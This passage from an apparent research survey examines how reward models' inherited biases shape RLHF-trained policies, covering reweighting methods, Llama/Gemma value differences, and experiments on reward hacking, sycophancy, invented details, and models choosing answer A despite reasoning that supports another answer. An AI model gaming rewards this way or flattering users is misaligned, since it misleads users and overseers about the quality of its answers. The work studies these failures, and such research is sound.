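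Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the mismatch without new labels. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each pair of answers, a and b, the weight

π(a) · π(b) / (π₀(a) · π₀(b))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. Pairs that the current policy is still likely to write count for more. In expectation, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the loss on new pairs from the current policy. The researchers alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model, and after each round they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

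They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. But most of the gain may not come from the weights. In a separate test, PPO reached 59.6%, and moving only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

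The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying enormously. A pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to write than the starting policy still gets about 90% of the weight of a pair that both are equally likely to write. Higher powers, which make the weights more unequal, did no better. The experiments are therefore good evidence for retraining in rounds, but weak evidence that matching the policy's distribution caused the improvement.

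Two later methods use the policy's current answers, labeled by the reward model itself. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the reward model predict the average score for each prompt. They treat answers that score well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, then train the reward model to separate the two groups further. The reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the win rate of a policy trained with it rose from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

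In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also give the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes while processing an answer. A small added module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, they retrain only this module and the final scoring layer, using the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new comparison.

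The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, for a Llama 3 8B policy trained with RLOO.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| Hidden states, no retraining | 24.4% |
| Random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| Hidden states and retraining | 34.5% |

The hidden states contributed useful information, since replacing them with noise gave a worse result than using a frozen reward model. But the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%, so it may have improved in general and not only become a better match for this policy. The frozen reward model, which was built on Llama, also raised a Qwen policy's win rate from 15.5% to 21.9%, so a reward model can improve a policy from another model family without being adapted to it.

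Retraining a reward model on its own labels can't be relied on to remove its biases. If it overrates flattery, it tends to label flattering answers as better in the new comparisons, and retraining on them strengthens the error. Correcting such a bias takes information from outside the reward model, such as new human judgements or an answer key.

### Whether the preferences should match too

Malik and colleagues' PPO results provide little evidence on whether a reward model and its policy should have the same preferences, because the benchmark averages don't show whether a reward model's biases reinforced the policy's habits or opposed them. The reward models with flipped labels had altered preferences along with matching weights and prompts, and training with the worst of them lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But reversing judgements of quality is very different from adding a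 limited bias against one habit.

In principle, developers can match a reward model's weights and data to the policy's while giving it different preferences. They could build the reward model from the policy's own checkpoint, train it on the policy's answers, and then subtract a penalty for hedging because this policy hedges too much. Data closer to the policy's answers would make the reward gap easier to estimate, so the fourth view could help developers apply the third.

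One drawback of a shared origin is that the reward model and policy may also share preferences. Malik and colleagues tested reward models on 977 prompts, with answers from eight language models. They found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. This held for both sets of training comparisons. If such a reward model favours what its policy already tends to write, it acts like the bonus α · log π₀(y) with a positive α, which makes common answers more common. Reward models may also inherit biases about values from their base models.

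*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a policy is rewarded only for answers to which a second language model assigns high probability. If the second model is the starting policy π₀ and the reward is log π₀(y), ideal training sharpens the policy's existing preferences and can't reverse any of them.

When Gorbett and Shirazi trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with its own probabilities as the reward, judges preferred the result to the untrained model 63.0% of the time. This rose to 70.0% when a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model supplied the probabilities. Taking them from a larger Qwen model gave no gain over using the small model's own, though the larger Qwen model was still less than half the size of the Gemma model.

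Sharing errors seems to do similar harm in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers matched a chosen target. Accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose by 1.5 points when the target was the model's own most common answer, by 4.5 points when it was the consensus of three models from other families, and by 5.5 points when it was the correct answer. The paper attributes the advantage of the consensus to the other models not sharing the policy's systematic mistakes. But two of the three had 7 billion parameters, so their greater ability may explain part of the advantage.

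## Whether reward models and policies inherit the same biases

A reward model can offset a policy's habits only if its own biases differ from them, which depends on where its biases come from. If they come mostly from the language model the reward model was built from, a reward model from the policy's own family will tend to reinforce the policy's habits, and one from another family may correct them. If they come mostly from the human comparisons used to train the reward model, the choice of base model matters much less.

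### Values that come from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for inherited values in one-word answers. It built on exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the reply to a question. Earlier work had applied this method to ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

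For a broader test, Christian and colleagues gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only nouns from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency words are about individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion words are about relationships ("family", "friendship").

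Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing", so the models weren't favouring the same words regardless of context. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

On average, both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

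A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than like a value.

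Ten reward models is a small sample, and three of the four Gemma-based ones had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in two language models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the probabilities they gave to 82 of the nouns, Llama leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion. This was true of both the chat and the pretrained-only versions, so the difference existed before any preference training.

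### How much preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of these two base models, using identical data and settings, to see how preference training affects the inherited values. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the full token search on it.

When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stopped narrowing well before training ended. Both models had moved towards each other: the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

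In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, the gap shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

The gap persisted in two cases. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models called GRMs, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, also still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons. The GRM method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text while training it to score, which may also preserve the base model's values.

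A developer therefore can't assume that a large preference dataset has erased the base model's influence. They also can't assume that the influence survives, because standard training nearly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. Both conclusions rest on small models and one pair of values.

### What an inherited bias would do to a policy

The ideal-reward formula can also take an existing model as its target. At β = 1, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is the log-ratio of their probabilities, log(π_Llama(y) / π_Gemma(y)). Christian and colleagues call this an implicit reward.

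The raw log-ratio is a poor guide because it can be huge for tokens that neither model is likely to write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in ten trillion, the log-ratio is 9.2. The weighted score therefore multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The junk token then scores about five billionths, while a word that Llama writes 40% of the time and Gemma 5% of the time scores 0.47. As a check, a copy of Gemma was fine-tuned to answer with ten words about authority, and the weighted score ranked all ten at the top of the list.

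In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among the 85,517 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a symbol for bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Training Gemma with a reward model that has exactly this implicit reward would replace its lean towards communion with Llama's lean towards agency. If the right balance lies in between, training would reach it only with weaker optimization pressure. Reversing the sign of the reward gives the one that turns Llama into Gemma.

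A real Llama-based reward model has no information about Gemma, however, so its bias is unlikely to take this form. A simpler assumption is a bonus like the one for typical answers, but based on the probabilities of the reward model's own base, π_B:

r(y) = V(y) + α · log π_B(y)

With V again the true reward and α now the strength of the inheritance, the ideal trained policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · π_B(y)^(αβ) · exp(βV(y))

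Suppose "Freedom" and "Love" are the only two available answers and are equally good. Suppose also that, before training, a Gemma policy chooses "Freedom" 20% of the time and a Llama policy 67%. The table shows how often each would choose "Freedom" after training.

| Policy | Reward model's base | αβ = 0.5 | αβ = 1 | αβ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma | 11% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | Llama | 26% | 33% | 50% |
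| Llama | Gemma | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama | Llama | 74% | 80% | 89% |

A reward model from the policy's own family strengthens the policy's existing bias, while one from the other family counteracts it. At αβ = 1, the two mixed pairings give the same result because the formula multiplies the same two distributions in either order. At higher values, the reward model's base model influences the result more than the original policy does. At αβ = 2, for example, the Llama policy trained with a Gemma-based reward model chooses "Freedom" less often than the original Gemma policy.

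Any reward can only re-weight answers the policy is already likely to produce, though Gorbett and Shirazi argue this specifically about scorers from the policy's own family. A scorer from another family can rank those answers differently than one from the same family would.

The size of α for real reward models is unknown. Christian and colleagues report how reward models rank words, but how far a policy moves depends on the gap in scores, which can't be determined from ranks alone.

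### Predictions for a crossed experiment

The natural test is to train a Llama policy and a Gemma policy separately with a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, for four pairings in total. Each view of reward bias predicts a different result.

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A reward bias is harmful whatever the policy | The less biased reward model gives the better result with both policies. |
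| Harm depends on what the starting policy produces | Scored samples from each starting policy predict the change in each pairing, which is small if the policy is already one-sided. |
| Opposite biases correct each other | Mixed pairings end closer to the target share, if the target lies between the two defaults and the pressure is not too high. |
| Reward model and policy should share an origin | Same-family pairings gain more true reward. |

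The last two predictions could both hold, since a mixed pairing might balance values better but improve quality less. An experiment would have to measure both the balance of values and the gain in quality to separate the two effects.

Christian and colleagues expect the biases they found in reward models to affect policies trained with such models, but they did not train any policies. Shang and colleagues trained four starting policies with reward models that included Llama- and Gemma-based ones, but they compared true reward rather than the values the policies expressed.

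### Qwen and Llama policies trained by Qwen and Llama reward models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a two-by-two experiment of this kind with Qwen and Llama, though they did not measure agency and communion. Their policies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and the same supervised fine-tuning. The reward models learned from a shared pool of answers written in equal shares by Qwen, Llama and a third family, OLMo. The Qwen base made a more accurate reward model from the same data, so the researchers trained it on 3,000 comparisons and the Llama base on 20,000, which brought both to 79.8% accuracy. They trained each pairing of policy and reward model three times with RLOO at a pressure of 200. The average score of two much larger reward models served as the true reward.

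Wang and colleagues mainly measure the share of the gain in the reward model's score that has no matching gain in true reward. By the end of training, this share was 41% for the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model and 43% with the Llama one. For the Llama policy, it was 66% with the Llama reward model and 61% with the Qwen one. The choice of policy made a large difference, which they attribute to the Llama policy being weaker and having less real improvement available. Using a reward model from the same family as the policy made almost no difference, with an estimated effect of 0.2 percentage points, plus or minus about 10, at an equal KL distance of 4.

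This is evidence that shared pretraining doesn't help or hurt much. Because all of these reward models started from pretrained bases, it doesn't test the effect of shared post-training, which seemed to explain the drop from mismatched checkpoints in *RewardBench 2*.

The reward models favoured policies from their own families. They rated a same-family policy's answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher, relative to the true reward, than reward models from other families did. This is partly because every reward model overrated answers to which its own base model assigned high probability, which is the inheritance that α describes. However, the gap hardly changed as N increased from 1 to 256 in best-of-N selection. A bonus that applies equally to everything a policy writes has no effect on training, but it could still mislead a developer who uses a reward model to compare policies from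 different families.

The amount of training data had a much larger effect than whether the reward model and policy came from the same family. Under best-of-64, the share of the gain not matched by true reward fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000. The difference between same-family and mixed pairings never exceeded 2.7 points.

The two reward models had very different effects on behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked each trained policy 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented law or novel.

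| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

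When trained with the Qwen reward model, both policies learned to invent details nearly every time. When trained with the Llama reward model, both learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. The reward model determined the direction of the change, which is consistent with the view that a reward model's bias is harmful regardless of the policy, but the policy affected the size of the change. Training with the Llama reward model multiplied the odds of an unanswered question by about 18 for the Qwen policy and about 180 for the Llama policy.

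The Llama reward model did not simply inherit the Llama policy's habits. The starting policy invented details 95% of the time, and training with the reward model built from the same base made it do so much less. The initial reward gap would not have predicted this drop, because the reward model scored the starting policy's invented details 0.56 standard deviations above its honest admissions of ignorance. During training, the policy probably learned ways of not answering that scored better than its original admissions.

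The Llama reward model discouraged answers even to real questions, so two policies that invent too much gave far fewer correct answers. Its bias looks like a useful complement to theirs, but a constant offset has this drawback when a policy can't distinguish the questions it should answer from those it shouldn't.

It is less certain that pretraining caused the difference between the reward models. The policies were trained against only one reward model from each family, and the Qwen reward model had learned from less than a sixth as many comparisons as the other. Some of the difference could come from the amount of data or the particular training run.

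Both reward models also failed to penalize answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion. They scored these answers about the same as answers that did not adopt it, although the true reward for adopting it was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training left the tendency to follow wrong suggestions almost unchanged in all four pairings. This fits the covariance rule, under which a behaviour with no reward gap should not spread. It also shows a limit to mixing families, because a different reward model can't correct a tendency that it also fails to penalize.

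### How much of a policy's behaviour comes from its base model

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* that differences between base models persist in policies as well as in reward models, so the inherited biases of reward models are not the only ones that matter. They studied tact. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model chooses which of eight remarks the speaker would make.

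From these choices, the researchers estimated weights in a psychological model of polite speech. In this model, the probability of a remark is proportional to

exp(a · (w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · impression))

where a measures how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. Information is how well the remark conveys the true rating, and kindness is how good a rating it leads the listener to infer. Impression is how well it signals the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A separate parameter gives that balance, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

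Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two preference datasets. Some runs used PPO, and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In every combination, Qwen ended with more weight on information and less on impression than Llama. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset shifted both models but did not make them converge.

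The PPO runs cover only half of a two-by-two experiment, because both policies were trained with the same reward model, the Llama-based ArmoRM. In an exception to the general pattern, the projected balance moved to about 0.7 under PPO for both models with both datasets. Under DPO, Qwen's went almost to 1, while Llama's stayed closer to the middle. A strong shared reward may have made the two policies more alike on this measure, but we can't tell whether ArmoRM's Llama base contributed without runs that use a Qwen-based reward model. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so longer runs might also have brought the other weights closer together.

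A reward model and a policy with the same base model could still be sycophantic on different questions if their later training differed. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which moral and factual questions make models of 7 to 70 billion parameters give in to user pressure. The best predictor of which questions a released model gave in on was its own checkpoint after DPO. A model with the same base but different post-training was a much worse predictor, and the base model itself was the worst.

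### Shared styles

A reward model's style preferences also do not follow its base model closely in the correlations between reward and style that Fein and colleagues report. They nevertheless warn that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model favours the style of their common base. The table leaves out DeBERTa, whose base was not among the ten language models they compared.

| Reward model | Correlation with its own base model's style | Correlation with Llama-3.1-8B's style | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's style |
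|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

All of them, and DeBERTa, favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B most, although none had it as a base. Both Qwen-based reward models favoured Llama-3.1-8B's style over that of their own base. The preference data, which often contains answers from a few popular model families, is a more likely source of these preferences than the base model. Answer quality may also play a part, since several of the negative correlations were with older or very small models, whose typical answers may really be worse.

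A reward model's family name is therefore a poor guide to whether it will favour the policy's style. Developers would do better to sample answers from the policy and check whether the more typical ones score higher than others of equal quality. The published correlations come from answers by 24 language models, so they don't show how strongly style affects scores among one policy's answers.

### Shared mistakes

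Similar mistakes could matter more than similar styles. If a reward model and a policy both believe the same falsehood, the policy's wrong answers are common *and* highly scored, so training reinforces them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so their measure corrects for this:

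similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would choose the same option if their mistakes were independent. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, not only their top choices.)

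Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since capable models resemble capable judges and also answer more questions correctly. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

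In a second experiment, they fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, a setup called weak-to-strong generalization. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models gained most on tasks where they and the smaller models made different mistakes. The correlation between the models' similarity and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

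Part of the gain came from knowledge the student lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the student got wrong even after training on the true answers. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly.

These results favour a supervisor with different knowledge, but they only partly apply to reward models. They are correlations, and the researchers did not test the effect of making one model more or less similar to another. Labels can also teach a student an answer it would never have given, whereas a reward model's different knowledge helps only if the policy sometimes produces the right answer.

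Choosing a reward model from a different family than the policy may also reduce shared errors less than it once did. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models on a public leaderboard, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, a reward model from another family is less likely to catch the errors of a strong policy than those of a weak one.

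## What happens when one reward trains different policies

The odds rule predicts that if policies share a reward and the reward gap is the same for all of them, ideal training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the same factor in each. The policy that showed the behaviour most at the start should therefore still show it most at the end. In the *Rent-Seeking Language Models* experiment, a shared reward model moved the Qwen and Llama policies in the same direction but by very different amounts. Other experiments cover more models and more kinds of behaviour, and the policies' defaults predict the outcome in only some of them.

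### One length bias and two policies

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) used one reward model to train two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, strongly favours longer answers. On 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, it scored that answer higher only 20.3% of the time. The other answer in each pair was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting.

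They also edited the reward model's final scoring layer to weaken its response to features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. This raised its accuracy on those pairs to 56.1%. They then ran 80 rounds of GRPO on each policy, once with the original reward model and once with an edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the trained policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Mean words |
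|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Both policies became wordier with the original reward model, as expected from its bias. But Qwen started out less wordy than Llama and ended up wordier. Under the odds rule, this can't happen if the reward gap is the same for both. Training multiplied the odds of a wordy answer by 2.5 for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama. The factor p(1 − p) was too similar to explain this difference, at 0.25 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama. If Llama's odds had also risen by a factor of 2.5, 83% of its answers would have been wordy.

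Qwen's sycophancy may have risen more than Llama's because the reward gap was larger among Qwen's answers, or the difference may be due to chance. With 100 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so Llama's rise of 4 points may not be real. The two policies started with the same rate of sycophancy, and even the 17-point difference between their rises is less than twice its standard error if the samples are independent.

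Qwen doesn't appear more susceptible under best-of-N either. When Liu and colleagues raised N from 16 to 256 with the original reward model, the share of wordy answers stayed at 65% for Qwen and rose from 70% to 74% for Llama.

The quality scores fit the view that the bias's harm depends on the policy. Qwen did better with the edited reward model than with the original, while Llama did equally well with both, so the bias seems to have lowered only Qwen's quality. The edited reward model also left Qwen slightly wordier than at the start and Llama less wordy, which brought the two policies closer together in a way that a constant offset can't. These differences are small for a test of 100 prompts.

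### Biases that a policy seldom triggers

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a reward to see which ones a policy would exploit. One language model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The difference between the total and the first judge's score showed how much the policy gained from the planted bias.

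The researchers tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part layout. They planted each in VerInstruct, a set of prompts that tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. All eight runs trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B, so the variation came from how that policy tends to answer different kinds of prompt.

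The table gives the training step at which each bias took hold, defined as the point when the total score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Rewarded feature | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Three-part layout | 301 | Not exploited |

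Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy failed to exploit two of the biases because the features were too rare in those domains for it to find them in time. A kind wish, for example, is a more natural ending for medical advice than for a reply to a formatting instruction. With the same policy, the bonus for blessings worked faster than any other on HealthBench but had no visible effect on VerInstruct. However, the researchers did not report how often either feature appeared before training, so rarity remains a hypothesis. The domains also differed in their prompts and rubrics, not only in the policy's habits.

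They explain the timing of the six exploited biases differently, by whether each feature tended to occur in answers with good clean scores during the first 60 steps. Blessings on HealthBench were about as common in good answers as in bad ones (odds ratio 1.02), while self-praise on VerInstruct was much rarer in good answers (odds ratio 0.53). This explanation is close to the covariance rule, because the full reward gap is the bonus plus the difference in clean score between answers with and without the feature. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset step was −0.83.

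Their tests with other bonuses weaken this explanation. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the rewarded words on HealthBench, yet it took hold far later (step 316 versus 133 at 0.3, and 262 versus 70 at 1.0). Something else must have slowed it down, and the policy's ability to produce the layout is a good candidate. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the layout only 66% of the time, but each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. Once the layout had appeared, it spread no faster with the larger bonus, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence in both cases.

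The harm also varied. On instruction following, the policy ended below its starting score with each of the three biases it exploited. On HealthBench, the policy started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 when trained without a planted bias. Rewarding self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, while rewarding words and blessings still raised it, but only to 44.4 and 43.2.

All of this concerns one small model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable automatic checkers, describes similar differences between models. In one study it covers, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of a similar size.

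### Rewards that cannot separate two habits

When two habits earn the same reward, the reward can't determine which one training strengthens. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created such a case in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right on every question, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by always choosing A. As a control, they trained the same models with the answers shuffled. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

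The biased training affected the models very differently. Compared with the control condition, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised how often it chose A from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 67% to 26%, and it chose A almost every time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy and seldom chose A, although the largest Llama model collapsed.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the bias toward the letter A emerged during training. A prior preference doesn't explain it, since Llama's initial rate of 26% is almost exactly what a policy with no preference would show. They also warn against inferring how susceptible a model is from its size or initial accuracy.

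How often the policy is right by default may still matter. If a model already solves 95% of the questions, nearly all its sampled answers earn full reward, and GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from. A model that solves 67% has about five times as much variance in its reward, and so more to gain from a shortcut. Llama's 82% doesn't fit this pattern neatly. But the training began with stages in which the models had to answer before writing any reasoning, so the relevant figure may be their accuracy without reasoning, which was probably lower.

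Lost mathematical ability does not fully explain the biased models' wrong answers. The table shows how often a model chose a wrong option even though its reasoning supported the correct answer, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Model | Trained with shuffled answers | Trained with the answer always at A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% |
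| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4% | 9% |

A stricter check, based only on whether the correct final number appeared in the reasoning, gave lower figures, such as 19% for the biased Qwen2.5-3B. Both measures show models that worked out the answer but still chose A.

A reward with no information is the extreme case. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They report that its accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 13.8 with a reward for formatting alone and 24.1 with a reward for *wrong* answers, compared with 29.1 with a reward for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under these spurious rewards.

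A random reward has no covariance with any behaviour, so under the covariance theorem it should change nothing. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the change to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can usefully move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4% before the update stops pushing it. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, so clipping never stops its rise. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and the common ones can become more likely even when the reward is random.

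Shao and colleagues single out the habit of writing program code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math did this in about 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% after. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama almost never does it, before or after training. On this account, a random reward helps a policy whose strongest habit happens to be a good one.

The same habit doesn't help every model. *Mirage or Method?* notes that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model improved mainly by switching from code to ordinary language. On logic puzzles, rewarding correct answers made Qwen2.5-7B use less code, while random and format rewards didn't significantly change how often it used code.

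Other researchers dispute the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen the test during pretraining. On a benchmark that Qwen can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards push the model from reasoning towards recalling stored answers.

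Contamination may not fully explain the gains either. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Mirage or Method?* found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task, where it hardly used code, so the habit of using code can't explain every gain.

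Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection. They compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official and standardized evaluations of the same models, and they argue that the papers understated the starting models' accuracy. If they are right, part of the reported improvement is ability the model already had, which better prompting could have revealed without training.

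The contrast between Qwen and Llama is still good evidence that a policy's history affects its response to a reward. But it matters a lot whether the policy had learned a useful habit, which a developer could hope to use on new problems, or had memorized test questions, which only makes a benchmark misleading.

### Changing a policy's earlier training

Comparing versions of one model removes many of the differences between model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints from successive points in a model's pretraining. The earliest checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy when they started from checkpoints in mid-training, a more selective stage that follows general pretraining.

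This result makes it hard to attribute the effect of random rewards to the training algorithm alone, since the same algorithm did little for earlier checkpoints. It doesn't settle the dispute over Qwen, though, because good habits and memorized answers can both build up during pretraining.

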